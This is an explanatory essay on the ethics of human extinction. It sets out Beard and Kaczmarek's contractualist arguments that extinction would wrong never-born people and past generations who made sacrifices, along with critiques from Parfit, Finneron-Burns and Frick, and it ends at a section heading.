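# SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek on the Wrongness of Human Extinction

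## Why do some philosophers think human extinction could wrong no one?

The ethics of human extinction concerns whether the end of humanity would be bad, whether it would be wrong to cause it, and why. Until recently, few philosophers worked on it. Many assumed that extinction would be terrible and turned directly to how to avoid it, as the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’*. SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, who were both at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they began writing on the subject, took up the narrower question of whether causing human extinction would wrong anyone. To wrong someone, in this sense, is to fail that person in particular, so that they have grounds for complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek think that ending humanity would wrong people, and they have given two quite different accounts of who those people are.

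A case by the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows why the claim that human extinction would be wrong needs an argument. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) asked readers to suppose that people discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life. Eventually the last of them dies, and human history ends. Would that be bad, and would these people have acted wrongly?

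In this story there is no war or plague, nobody dies early, and everyone gets what they chose. The thousand-year people can hardly complain, and their ancestors are dead and, one might think, past caring. The only others who could complain are the descendants who would otherwise have lived, but they never exist.

Parfit thought the choice would be wrong and would probably make things go very much worse, given what humanity's successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he took the opposite view seriously. Some pessimists hold it because they think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict life on anyone. Parfit found this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but much less so for a future whose inhabitants could prevent most suffering. Others are optimists about life who hold that an outcome cannot be worse, or an act wrong, if it is worse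 for no one. Parfit called these ideas "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates the common thought behind them with Parfit's earlier words, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson's quip that people favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

### The argument from forgone lives

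According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), people who want avoiding extinction to be a global priority most often argue that if humanity ends, an enormous number of people who would have had good and happy lives will never have them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that this would make ending humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument about "astronomical waste" is similar.

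The lives that extinction would prevent can be valued in more than one way. Utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being count the well-being those lives would have contained. Non-utilitarians can do something similar. Parfit described the Simple View, on which anyone's existence is in itself good if that person's life is worth living, and this goodness does not shrink as more people come to exist, so the total has no upper limit. Another approach does not rely on any single value. Future people would bring with them many of the things that are valuable according to rival moral theories, so someone who gives even a little credence to those theories should find the scale of the loss hard to ignore.

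By this count, if the population would have stayed steady and a year of life is worth the same in either future, the two futures in the thousand-year case contain equal amounts of good life for the first thousand years. All the good life that would have come after that is lost, with nothing gained in return.

This kind of reasoning is also one of the main arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, often because so many people could live in it. Richard Pettigrew writes in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that longtermists want to devote much of humanity's resources to making a long, happy future for sentient beings more likely.

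### Why contractualists cannot simply count the lives

Some moral theories do not allow this sum. The most relevant here is the contractualism that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To test a principle, one compares the objections each person could raise against it with those people could raise against the alternatives. Morality, on this view, is a matter of being able to justify oneself to each person separately.

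Not every objection is admissible. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, a talk he gave in 2016, picked out two limits and named them.

Under the Impersonalist Restriction, nobody may reject a principle on the ground that it leads to impersonally worse outcomes. Véronique Munoz-Dardé (2019), in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*, gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples of the values that Scanlon excludes in this way. Scanlon does not deny that such values are real. He thinks that the pain of animals gives people reason to relieve it, and that ignoring this reason is "a moral fault". His claim is about the part of morality concerned with what people owe to one another. Grounds for rejecting a principle there have to reflect the concern that people owe to other individuals, and impersonal reasons by definition do not.

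Under the Individualist Restriction, individuals can object to a principle only because of what it would mean for single people. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him from an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many viewers are enjoying. If the audience is large enough, someone who adds up pleasures will leave Jones where he is. Scanlon would rescue him, because no individual viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's and no one experiences the viewers' combined pleasure.

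The Impersonalist and Individualist Restrictions both undermine the argument from forgone lives. Sidgwick assessed the loss from what he called "the point of view of the universe", which the Impersonalist Restriction rules out. The argument also gets its force from the number of lives forgone, but on the simplest form of the Individualist Restriction, a trillion people who never exist would together have no stronger a case than the single person among them with the strongest case.

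It is doubtful that even one of the people missing from the thousand-year case has a valid complaint. Scanlon says that people who do not exist yet but will exist may have moral claims on those alive now. Someone who will drink polluted water in two hundred years, for example, can object to the pollution. But the missing people are merely possible people, who would exist if humanity chose one way and will never exist if it chooses the other. In his talk, Parfit agreed that nobody applying Scanlon's test can defensibly appeal to what such people could reject.

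Parfit called the underlying idea the No Complainants Claim, which holds that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody who exists at some time. He reached it by contrasting a couple who knowingly have a child whose life will be full of suffering, and so harm an actual person, with a couple who decline to have a child who would have been happy, and so fail nobody. Scanlon's theory leads to the same conclusion about extinction if we add a premise that Parfit supplied, that no one can reasonably reject a principle unless its acceptance would be worse for them in some way. Never existing is not worse for anyone, so failing to create people wrongs no one.

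Unlike the optimists' principle that an act is never wrong if it is worse for no one, the No Complainants Claim allows that a person can have a complaint about an act that did not leave them worse off. Parfit remarked that some of the clearest cases involve wronging people after they are dead. He granted that the claim had psychological and moral force and said he would return to it, but he never did. He died on 2 January 2017, the day after he sent the unfinished essay to a journal.

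In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard observe that, on certain plausible views, a unanimous decision by humanity to end itself would not be wrong, because it would wrong nobody. Parfit's thousand-year people make roughly this decision.

One solution is to change the theory. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop both restrictions, for reasons not specific to extinction. He argued against the Impersonalist Restriction by imagining a community that adopts a "selfish" energy policy, which is slightly better for its members but very bad for the quality of life more than a century later. The policy would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living later would owe their existence to it. Their lives are worth living, so they cannot say that the policy made them worse off. If only personal objections count, nobody seems able to reject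 a principle that permits the policy. Parfit thought that people who exist should be able to reject such a principle simply because the policy makes things go much worse.

Parfit argued against the Individualist Restriction by describing Jack and a million other patients, who would all otherwise die at thirty. Doctors can give either Jack forty more years or every patient, including Jack, five more years. Scanlon's view favours giving Jack the forty years, and Parfit called that "clearly false". The example has some bearing on extinction because both cases set a large good for one person against a vast number of smaller goods for others, and the numbers seem to matter.

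A contractualist who took Parfit's advice could condemn extinction without identifying a victim. But they may have to give up something important, since Scanlon regards the Individualist Restriction as central to the guiding idea of his theory and as what makes it a clear alternative to utilitarianism. Parfit replied that contractualists could still set themselves apart by giving more weight to the claims of people who are worse off. Most of the debate over extinction, however, has been among people who want to see how much can be said with the restrictions left largely in place.

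### Two replacements for the standard argument

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation
- it would cause existing people pain or death
- it would bring psychological traumas of various kinds

She concluded that a contractualist can object to human extinction only because of the pain or death of existing people and the psychological trauma. The millions who would never be born don't count because, in her view, only people who did, do or will actually exist can be wronged. Distinguished thinkers have also objected to the loss of civilisation. In 1984, Parfit described people for whom the worst thing about the destruction of mankind would be the end of the sciences, the arts and moral progress, whose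 highest achievements still lay ahead. But this looks like the kind of impersonal value that Scanlon's test excludes.

On Finneron-Burns's account, the wrongness of extinction depends largely on how humanity ends. A nuclear war would give billions of people grounds for complaint, but the thousand-year people gain about nine centuries of life. They might feel some grief at being the last, but they chose it, and the grief probably wouldn't outweigh what they gained. If their choice is seriously wrong, her two grounds do not seem to explain why.

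Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), also rejects the idea that extinction is bad because of the good lives it would prevent, but he proposes that humanity has "final" value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the making of art, and to humanity's sense of its own history. Cherishing or protecting something valuable in this way does not commit a person to wanting more instances of it, so Frick can say that humanity should last without saying that it should be as numerous as possible. He argues that if the point were only to have more happy people, it would be no worse for many trillions to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer time.

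Frick, too, wants humanity to last "in a flourishing state", not merely to survive. He imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next appears, so nobody knows of any earlier people. The species survives, but much of what people value in humanity is lost.

Finneron-Burns has since questioned what Frick means by "humanity". One can respect the value of the Great Sphinx without wanting a second one. But humans die, so if "humanity" simply means all human beings taken together, one could respect its value without creating more people, and the species would die out. She thinks a forest is a better comparison, because people who value a forest don't have to plant other forests but do have to keep planting trees in it. Frick has told her that he does not mean to conclude that extinction would be acceptable. The forest comparison seems to give him most of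 what he needs to avoid that conclusion, though it leaves open how many people it takes to keep humanity going.

Frick's view gives the thousand-year people a reason to reconsider, but it does not obviously identify anyone whom they wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek describe him as giving up the Impersonalist Restriction while keeping the Individualist one, but he may have given up both, since his objection no longer concerns what extinction would do to any single human being. A follower of Scanlon might instead treat humanity's final value as Scanlon treats the pain of animals, as a source of real moral reasons that lies outside what people owe to each other.

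Beard and Kaczmarek "broadly agree" with what both philosophers propose. They accept that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and early deaths it might cause, and because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole. They object only to the claim that there are no other reasons, and they add two. The first is that people who are never born can have a claim to exist, because existing would have been good for them. The second is that the sacrifices past people made for posterity would achieve less if there were no later generations.

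They developed these ideas, and some related ones, in the following papers:

- **2019:** *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, on the claims of people who are never born. It belongs to issue 5(1) of *Argumenta*, dated 2019, although the file went up in January 2020. Beard signed it as Simon Beard.
- **2019–2020:** *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), on the sacrifices of earlier generations. It appeared online in *Utilitas* in November 2019 and in print in 2020.
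- **2022:** *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, a chapter in a volume on Parfit's legacy. Beard and Kaczmarek argue there that Parfit had left all the parts needed for "Theory X", the satisfactory theory of population ethics that he spent much of his life looking for.
- **2024:** *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024), in *The Monist*, where they argue that moral concern for future well-being should diminish over time.
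- **Undated, after 2021:** *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a defence of the *Utilitas* paper against the criticisms that Finneron-Burns published as *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021).

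## Can people who are never born have a claim to exist?

Finneron-Burns leaves people who are never born out of account because of what she thinks it takes to wrong someone. Beard and Kaczmarek quote her argument at length, and it runs roughly like this:

1. To wrong a person is to fail to take that person's interests into account.
2. Taking someone's interests into account, when choosing a principle, means considering the burdens that the principle would place on them.
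3. If people follow a principle that permits them not to create some person X, then X never exists and bears no burdens.
4. So nobody in X's position can demand a justification, and not creating X wrongs no one.

Beard and Kaczmarek discuss two existing replies before giving their own. One is that we can wrong people without harming them. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has failed to take the pedestrian's interests into account, although by luck the pedestrian bears no burden. If the driver still wrongs the pedestrian, perhaps we can also wrong people who never exist, even though they bear no burden.

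Beard and Kaczmarek attribute this line of thought to Rahul Kumar. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that policies that endanger future generations can wrong the people who will live in the further future. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, explains the idea behind his view. An employer can work out what she owes an employee without knowing who will take the job, because what she owes depends on the type of person and situation. In the same way, someone who later lives in a world stripped of its resources fits the type "future person" and can complain on that basis, even if they would never have existed under a better policy. Martin is not convinced, because she thinks contractualism has to answer to the reasons of particular people, and in this case the type has an objection that the particular person lacks.

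Extinction raises a more basic difficulty for this reply. The pedestrian exists, and the inhabitants of the depleted world will exist, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody ever comes to fit the type. Finneron-Burns accepts Kumar's approach for people who will exist, but she thinks that actual people must be able to occupy a standpoint, and that an interest in existing cannot attach to one.

On the other reply, never existing is equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Missing out on a happy life would then be a loss. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this reply because it could make almost every act wrong. Nearly any act can affect who is born later, so whatever anyone did, some possible person would have suffered this loss and have a strong reason to reject the principle behind the act.

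Assigning the value zero to never existing is also problematic. In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist (2007) cites John Broome's comparison with logic, which has no temperature, but that doesn't mean its temperature is zero. Bykvist agrees, and adds that if a person never exists, there is nobody for whom anything could be neutral.

### Good for someone without being better for them

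Beard and Kaczmarek's own reply starts from the idea that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Bykvist distinguishes absolute benefits, which put a person in a state that is good for them, from comparative benefits, which put them in a state that is better for them than some alternative. The two often go together, as when someone wins the lottery and can then lead a fulfilling life. But a dying patient whose treatment dulls the pain without removing it benefits only comparatively. And if someone gives you intense pleasure when their only alternative was to give you even more, you benefit absolutely but not comparatively. Bykvist thinks that creating a person with a good life likewise gives them an absolute benefit but no comparative one.

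Parfit made a similar claim in his last essay, using Jeff McMahan's term "existential benefit". He argued that friendship is good in itself, not because it is better than having no friends, and that the same is true of most other good things in a life. Someone who receives them by coming into existence therefore benefits, even though there would otherwise have been nobody to go without them.

The case for existential benefits is easiest to see by starting with harms. Parfit imagined that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Most people would say that creating Sam harms him, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. If creating someone can harm them in this way, it is hard to see why it cannot also benefit them. Kaczmarek and Beard use the same argument in their later reply to Finneron-Burns, saying it would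 be ad hoc to accept existential harms and dismiss existential benefits.

Their other defence in that reply concerns gratitude. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war during the Cold War. They cannot say that preventing it made them better off, but they are grateful to people such as Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders and so prevented nuclear weapons from being fired during false alarms. This gratitude does not seem misplaced, and Kaczmarek and Beard think the best explanation is that what these men did was good for those who are now grateful.

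The argument from Sam seems stronger than the one from gratitude, because gratitude may have other explanations. People may be grateful on behalf of parents and grandparents who would have died, or may simply think it good that the war did not happen, whether or not it was good for them in particular. Kaczmarek and Beard mention the second explanation but don't find it appealing. Also, everyone who feels this gratitude exists. Their gratitude may show that coming into existence was good for them, but it can't show that anyone would have had a complaint if they had never existed.

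### Parfit's wide principles

Parfit used existential benefits to compare whole outcomes. His Wide Person-Affecting Principle holds that one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. In his example, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Conceiving now would benefit the first child much less than waiting would benefit the second. Parfit thought this explained why Clare should wait, even though conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist.

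In the same way, he explained that the thousand-year people's choice would be bad because it would be much less good for them than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would have followed.

Parfit considered a principle of this kind in the 1980s but rejected it because it seemed to imply that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. He later came to think that he should have kept the principle and added to it. Under the resulting Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more.

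The following numbers are invented to show how the two parts interact. Everyone in a given future has the same level of well-being, and a life at level zero is not worth living.

| Future | People | Benefit to each | Benefit to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation with long lives, then extinction | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Many generations with good lives | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| A vast population with lives barely worth living | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

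The hundred people with good lives each receive a little less than each member of the long-lived generation, but eight times as much in total. They receive somewhat less in total than the vast population, but eighty times as much per person. Parfit thought it plausible that a much greater benefit of one kind, per person or in total, outweighs a slightly greater benefit of the other. On that view, the future with the hundred people is the best of the three.

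But the middle future beats extinction here partly because I chose 100 and 80.

In Parfit's story the gap is much larger. The long-lived people each live a thousand years instead of about eighty, so if benefits are proportional to years, each person gets more than twelve times as much. Parfit was inclined to think that benefits to each person matter more than benefits to all. The Dual Principle might therefore count heavily in favour of the long lives, but it does not give the relative weights needed to decide, and Parfit did not apply it to this case.

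### From a missed benefit to a wrong

Parfit's wide principles rank outcomes but don't settle whether an act wrongs anyone. He left that question open when he put off discussing the No Complainants Claim, though he gave some hints. He observed that someone who only wants to avoid giving others grounds for complaint can succeed by doing nothing, whereas people who create someone with a good life give that person a reason to be grateful. He allowed that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude, but he thought this was only a difference of degree.

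Beard and Kaczmarek say that they don't want to put words into Parfit's mouth. The argument they build from these hints can be set out in five steps:

1. People have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens.
2. Coming into existence with a good life is good for a person, even though never existing would not be worse for them.
3. A principle that permits extinction permits people to withhold this good when they could have provided it.
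4. To follow such a principle is to ignore the interests that possible people have in the outcome where they exist and are glad of it.
5. Those interests are grounds for rejecting the principle, so causing extinction wrongs the people who would have lived.

The argument is weakest where it moves from someone not receiving a benefit to someone being harmed or wronged. Beard and Kaczmarek write that failing to bring about the good outcome "would be bad for these people" and is a kind of harm to them. Parfit, whose account of benefits they use, says that never existing "could not even be bad for us", because there would be no one for it to be bad for. Beard and Kaczmarek credit Bykvist with first proposing this kind of argument, but he defends the view that failing to create people cannot benefit or harm them in any sense. He argues that a harm must be something a person can suffer. Parfit and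 Bykvist both support the claim that existing can be good for someone, but not the claim that never existing harms them.

With a more unusual metaphysics, one can still say that never existing harms people. According to Bykvist and Campbell in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Ingmar Persson argues that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. But this view would bring back the problem that led Beard and Kaczmarek to reject the neutral-life reply, since every act would again leave countless possible people worse off.

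Beard and Kaczmarek's argument is better without the word "harm". In its more careful form, the objection comes from someone who exists in the other outcome, is glad to be alive, and would reject a principle that ruled out their life. Contractualists already reason in a similar way when they compare principles before anyone acts on them and ask what people would say if a principle were adopted.

Even so, this person differs from someone like Sam, who can complain in the same world where someone wronged him. The happy person exists to object only if nobody has followed the principle. As Martin notes, Scanlon limits the people who can be wronged to "all those who do, have, or will actually exist". This limit excludes the happy person if people follow the principle, which is when their objection would matter.

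Parfit's essay contains a good reason to doubt that wrongness depends only on actual people. He compares Clare with Sarah, who could only have children who would live to forty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child, provided its life is likely to be well worth living. If Clare conceives now, she treats her child just as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because of the other child she could have had, who never exists. This helps Beard and Kaczmarek a good deal, since it suggests that facts about merely possible people can make an act wrong. But Parfit does not say that Clare wrongs the other child, and a contractualist who thinks that acting wrongly always means failing someone needs that further claim.

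Beard and Kaczmarek also point out that when the same people will exist whatever happens, burdening them and failing to benefit them are much the same. Contractualists have mostly thought about such cases, so they have not had to choose between the two ideas. That is a fair point, but we cannot learn from cases where the two ideas agree which one to rely on when they differ.

### Is existence an interest, and would such claims swamp all others?

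Finneron-Burns's second argument, which draws on Rivka Weinberg, is that existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, rather than an interest itself. Without it, there is nobody who could be at a disadvantage.

Beard and Kaczmarek answer that people care about the kind of life they would have, and that no one is claiming an interest in bare existence. A miserable life is against the interests of the person who lives it, and nobody has an interest in having or avoiding a neutral one. They think the argument is best read as saying that people have no moral standing regarding outcomes in which they don't exist. Read that way, it assumes that only burdens count, the point they dispute, so it adds little to Finneron-Burns's first argument.

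Her third objection appears in a footnote. If existing is a very great good, then a possible person's objection to not being created might outweigh any burden on the people who would have to create them, which would make almost every act or principle wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that contractualists have trouble weighing many kinds of claims, and that it would be ad hoc to exclude one kind for that reason. They also suggest that the problem could be contained if comparative and existential benefits give rise to different kinds of claim, with the claims of people who will exist anyway taking "a greater or lesser" degree of priority.

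Parfit thought that this sort of priority could not affect how good outcomes are. He asked readers to consider three futures:

- Tom lives to sixty and Dick to eighty.
- Tom lives to eighty and Harry to sixty.
- Dick lives to sixty and Harry to eighty.

In each of the three futures, one person lives to sixty and another to eighty, so the futures seem equally good. But suppose that extra years count for more when they go to someone who exists in both of the futures being compared. Then the ranking is circular, because the second future is better than the first for giving Tom a longer life, the third is better than the second for giving Harry one, and the first is better than the third for giving Dick one.

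Parfit was more sympathetic to giving existing people priority when the question is what someone ought to do. Suppose Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to eighty instead of someone else who will live to sixty. Parfit found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though things would go worse. The priority Beard and Kaczmarek give to existing people concerns people's claims, so it can avoid the circle.

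Another point in Beard and Kaczmarek's favour is that most everyday choices affect which people will exist, not whether anyone will. The claims of possible people therefore fall on both sides of such choices and may roughly cancel out, but they all count against extinction.

The right strength for existing people's priority is harder to determine. A whole life is such a large good that, if the priority is weak, people may often have a duty to have children they don't want. But a very strong priority could allow even modest burdens on existing people to justify letting humanity end. The thousand-year case is awkward for Beard and Kaczmarek. If Scanlon's Individualist Restriction holds, we compare the losses of individuals. Each existing person would lose about nine hundred years by giving up the long life, while each possible person would miss perhaps eighty. Priority weakens the possible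 person's claim further, so the existing people's claims appear to prevail. Beard and Kaczmarek can still say that the lost lives count against choosing the long life, but their argument does not seem to make that choice wrong overall unless the number of people also counts.

### Frick's case for neutrality

Frick's reasons for setting aside the value of extra lives depend less on contractualism. He defends what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person to the world, other things being equal, makes it neither better nor worse. Beard and Kaczmarek consider three arguments he gives for it.

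Frick says that neutrality fits well with the Procreation Asymmetry. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes the asymmetry as the view that there is no moral requirement to create happy people just because they would be happy, but there is a requirement not to create miserable ones. Beard and Kaczmarek think the two ideas fit together less well than they seem to. On many versions of neutrality, an extra life stops being neutral if it is good enough, whereas the asymmetry gives no reason to create even the happiest person. Frick prefers a version of neutrality without this upper limit. Beard and Kaczmarek also suspect that the asymmetry appeals to people partly because they think prospective parents should be free to decide for themselves whether to have children, which has little to do with whether an extra life has value.

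Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, has since given the asymmetry a deeper basis, arguing that reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence. This challenges Beard and Kaczmarek more seriously than the appeal to intuition does, because someone who accepts it can agree that existing is good for people and still deny that this is a reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions.

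Frick next argues that giving up neutrality would force people to revise many ordinary judgements. When governments assess road safety, for example, they count the lives saved and ignore the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that governments also ignore the descendants who will have bad lives, which neutrality does not tell them to do. A likelier explanation is that nobody knows enough about these distant lives to evaluate them. When a measure is meant to improve future lives, as with genetic research that would spare people disabilities, its effects on those lives do count.

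Finally, neutrality helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this but say that every theory of population ethics has some unwelcome implication. If extra good lives add no value but extra bad lives make an outcome worse, then adding a population much like the present one would make things worse, because a few of its people would suffer. Parfit called this kind of result absurd. If no future lives count at all, a future in which everyone suffers is no worse than one in which everyone flourishes.

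These replies weaken the support for neutrality without refuting it. Beard and Kaczmarek do not believe that anything in the paper could force a contractualist such as Finneron-Burns or Frick to change their mind. They accept that denying that possible people have claims is a legitimate position, and compare it to Presentism and Actualism, consequentialist views that also give possible people no claims. They insist only that contractualism does not require this position, so anyone who holds it needs a further argument. Many people think that neglecting future lives is a defect in those consequentialist views, and Beard and Kaczmarek write that contractualists might or might not eventually say the same about their own theory.

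## Would ending humanity wrong people who are already dead?

Someone who thinks merely possible people have no claims can still think the dead have some. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, published in *Utilitas*, Kaczmarek and Beard grant Parfit's No Complainants Claim and look for a complainant among the dead. Many earlier people gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity. If humanity chose to end itself, those sacrifices would do less good than they could have done, and Kaczmarek and Beard think this would wrong the people who made them.

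### Liver Transplant

Their main thought experiment is called Liver Transplant. Jeff is very sick, through no fault of his own, and needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger who has no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

Most people will feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, but it is not obvious how. Jeff never promised to stay sober, and his drinking takes nothing more from Michael, who loses ten years whatever Jeff does. It only changes what Michael's sacrifice achieves. Suppose that a sober Jeff would have lived another forty years. Michael's sacrifice could then have given Jeff four times as much life as Michael gave up, but because Jeff drank, it gave him only a thirtieth as much.

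Kaczmarek and Beard describe the difference in terms of moral worthwhileness, the degree to which the good that comes of a sacrifice makes up for the harm accepted by the person making it. On their view, Jeff wrongs Michael by making Michael's sacrifice much less worthwhile than it could have been.

A rival explanation is that Jeff's act seems wrong because it shows contempt for what Michael did. We can't tell from the case which explanation is right, because Jeff is both wasteful and ungrateful. Extinction could involve waste without ingratitude, since the people in Parfit's thousand-year case might honour their ancestors throughout their long lives and still have no children. If Jeff's attitude is what offends us, we can learn little about these people from Liver Transplant. Kaczmarek and Beard need the waste to be wrong even when the people responsible are grateful.

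### The Unfinished Business Account

From this case they draw a general principle, the Unfinished Business Account. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. Someone performs a supererogatory act, one that is good to do but beyond what duty requires.
2. The act is a great sacrifice for that person.
3. The person reasonably judges that it will enable a beneficiary to achieve a greater good.

If so, a beneficiary who fails to promote the good that the act made possible wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. The wrong is pro tanto, meaning it counts against what the beneficiary does, but other considerations can outweigh it.

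Most of the people who made sacrifices for posterity are dead, and Kaczmarek and Beard don't think that wasting a sacrifice makes things worse for the dead. To explain how the living can still owe the dead something, they use the legal philosopher Carl Wellman's idea of "surviving duties", which outlast the person they are owed to. If you promise a dying friend that you will look after her children, you take on a duty while she is alive, and her death doesn't release you from it. Liver Transplant seems to work the same way. Jeff's drinking would be no easier to excuse if Michael had died in an accident the day after the operation.

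But you and your friend were alive at the same time, as were Jeff and Michael. A person born in 2050 never overlapped with a soldier who died in 1916, so there was no duty between them that could survive the soldier's death. Perhaps the duty passes to whoever holds the benefits, as a debt can pass along with an estate. That seems reasonable, but it goes beyond Wellman's idea.

The case also differs from Liver Transplant because Jeff wastes a benefit meant for himself, while a generation that ends humanity has already had its share of what its ancestors made possible and cuts off the share of people who would have come later. The account can cover this, because it condemns the failure to promote the good even when someone else would have benefited.

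Kaczmarek and Beard can apply this account to the thousand-year case. Some of the long-lived people's ancestors suffered so that later generations could flourish. By choosing to be the last generation, the long-lived people make those sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been. Their choice therefore wrongs someone, and because even one ancestor with a genuine complaint is enough, the No Complainants Claim no longer rules out calling the choice wrong.

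### How much can the dead demand?

Even if ending humanity would wrong the dead, more is needed to show that the choice is wrong overall. Kaczmarek and Beard place two limits on obligations to the past. People cannot oblige others to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves. To be decisive, these obligations should also broadly fit the long-term interests of the living and be "consistent with our conception of the good life".

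The limits are sensible, but they make the thousand-year case difficult. A soldier who died at twenty instead of eighty gave up sixty years. Someone who turns down the thousand-year life to have children gives up about 920 years, more than fifteen times as many. If that counts as a sacrifice, the soldier cannot oblige anyone to make it.

Kaczmarek and Beard could say that going without a windfall is different from dying young, so someone who lives to eighty, as people always have, isn't sacrificing 920 years. They could also point out that humanity would survive even if only some people turned down the treatment. But each of those people would still give up just as much, while everyone else lived on for centuries. The account seems much stronger when the living would have to give up little to prevent extinction, for example if humanity were about to die out through carelessness.

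The limits also help with some of the objections to the account, including one about bad luck. Suppose Jeff stays sober, but a bus kills him four months after the operation. Michael's sacrifice has achieved just as little, yet Jeff has done nothing wrong. This is not a serious problem, because the account condemns failing to promote a good, and Jeff did what he could. Similarly, an asteroid that nobody could have stopped would make past sacrifices less worthwhile without anyone wronging the people who made them. If people could have deflected the asteroid at a modest cost and didn't, the dead would have a complaint.

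A harder objection is that most of our ancestors never thought about the far future. They went hungry so that their children could eat, or fought for people they knew. The third condition seems to exclude many of them, since they made no judgement about what their sacrifice would do for people thousands of years later. Some people clearly did think about humanity's survival. Kaczmarek and Beard mention Bertrand Russell and other members of the Committee of 100, who sought arrest to draw attention to the danger of nuclear weapons. A few such people are enough to answer the No Complainants Claim, but not to support the broader idea that extinction would betray all the generations who struggled to bring us here. A parent who suffered for her children's sake, and whose children went on to live well, seems to have got what she wanted.

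Even among people who did think about posterity, some may have wanted any later generations to live well without minding whether there were any. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, draws a similar distinction for other moral reasons. He argues that making sure nobody goes hungry is important but is no reason to keep humanity going, because it only matters if there are people to feed. He thinks that past injustices likewise give us reasons to remember them and make amends, but not compelling reasons to perpetuate the species. Knutzen isn't discussing sacrifices there, but Kaczmarek and Beard have to explain why a debt to the dead requires that there be future people, and not just that any future people be treated well. They can do this more easily for Russell, who was trying to prevent a catastrophe, than for someone who planted an orchard for whoever might come along.

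Despite its title, Knutzen's paper defends a different view, which he develops from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Knutzen argues that early extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short valuable cultural developments, such as the progress of science. This reason doesn't depend on anyone having made a sacrifice.

The account's limits deal fairly well with the worry that it lets the dead extort things from the living. Suppose a man ruins himself laying the foundations of an enormous cathedral, expecting his descendants to spend their lives finishing it. He shouldn't be able to bind them just by giving up a great deal first. Under the limits, his descendants need not give up more than he did, and their obligation to him is not decisive if the cathedral has no place in the lives they want to lead.

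However, this reply could weaken an argument against extinction. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* addresses a unanimous decision to end humanity, and the people who make it may have a conception of the good life that includes no descendants. If the cathedral builder's descendants can excuse themselves in this way, it is hard to see why the last generation can't. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that the survival of humanity is a much greater good than a cathedral, so the reasons to promote it are harder to outweigh. But their argument would then depend more on the value of the future and less on the sacrifice.

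The objection from bodily integrity is that humanity can't survive unless women bear children. Suppose a woman's grandmother went through terrible hardship so that the family would continue. It would be outrageous to tell the granddaughter that she must therefore get pregnant. The account doesn't have to imply this. Her grandmother's sacrifice may give her a reason to have children, but her authority over her own body can outweigh it, and an unwanted pregnancy may not fit her idea of a good life. Humanity's survival also doesn't depend on any particular woman. As long as enough people want children, nobody has to have them out of duty, and others can help by supporting parents or preventing disasters. This reply is convincing in ordinary circumstances. But if nobody wanted children, humanity could survive only if some women went through unwanted pregnancies. Respect for bodily integrity would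 then probably require letting humanity end, even if the dead had a complaint.

### Finneron-Burns's critique and the reply

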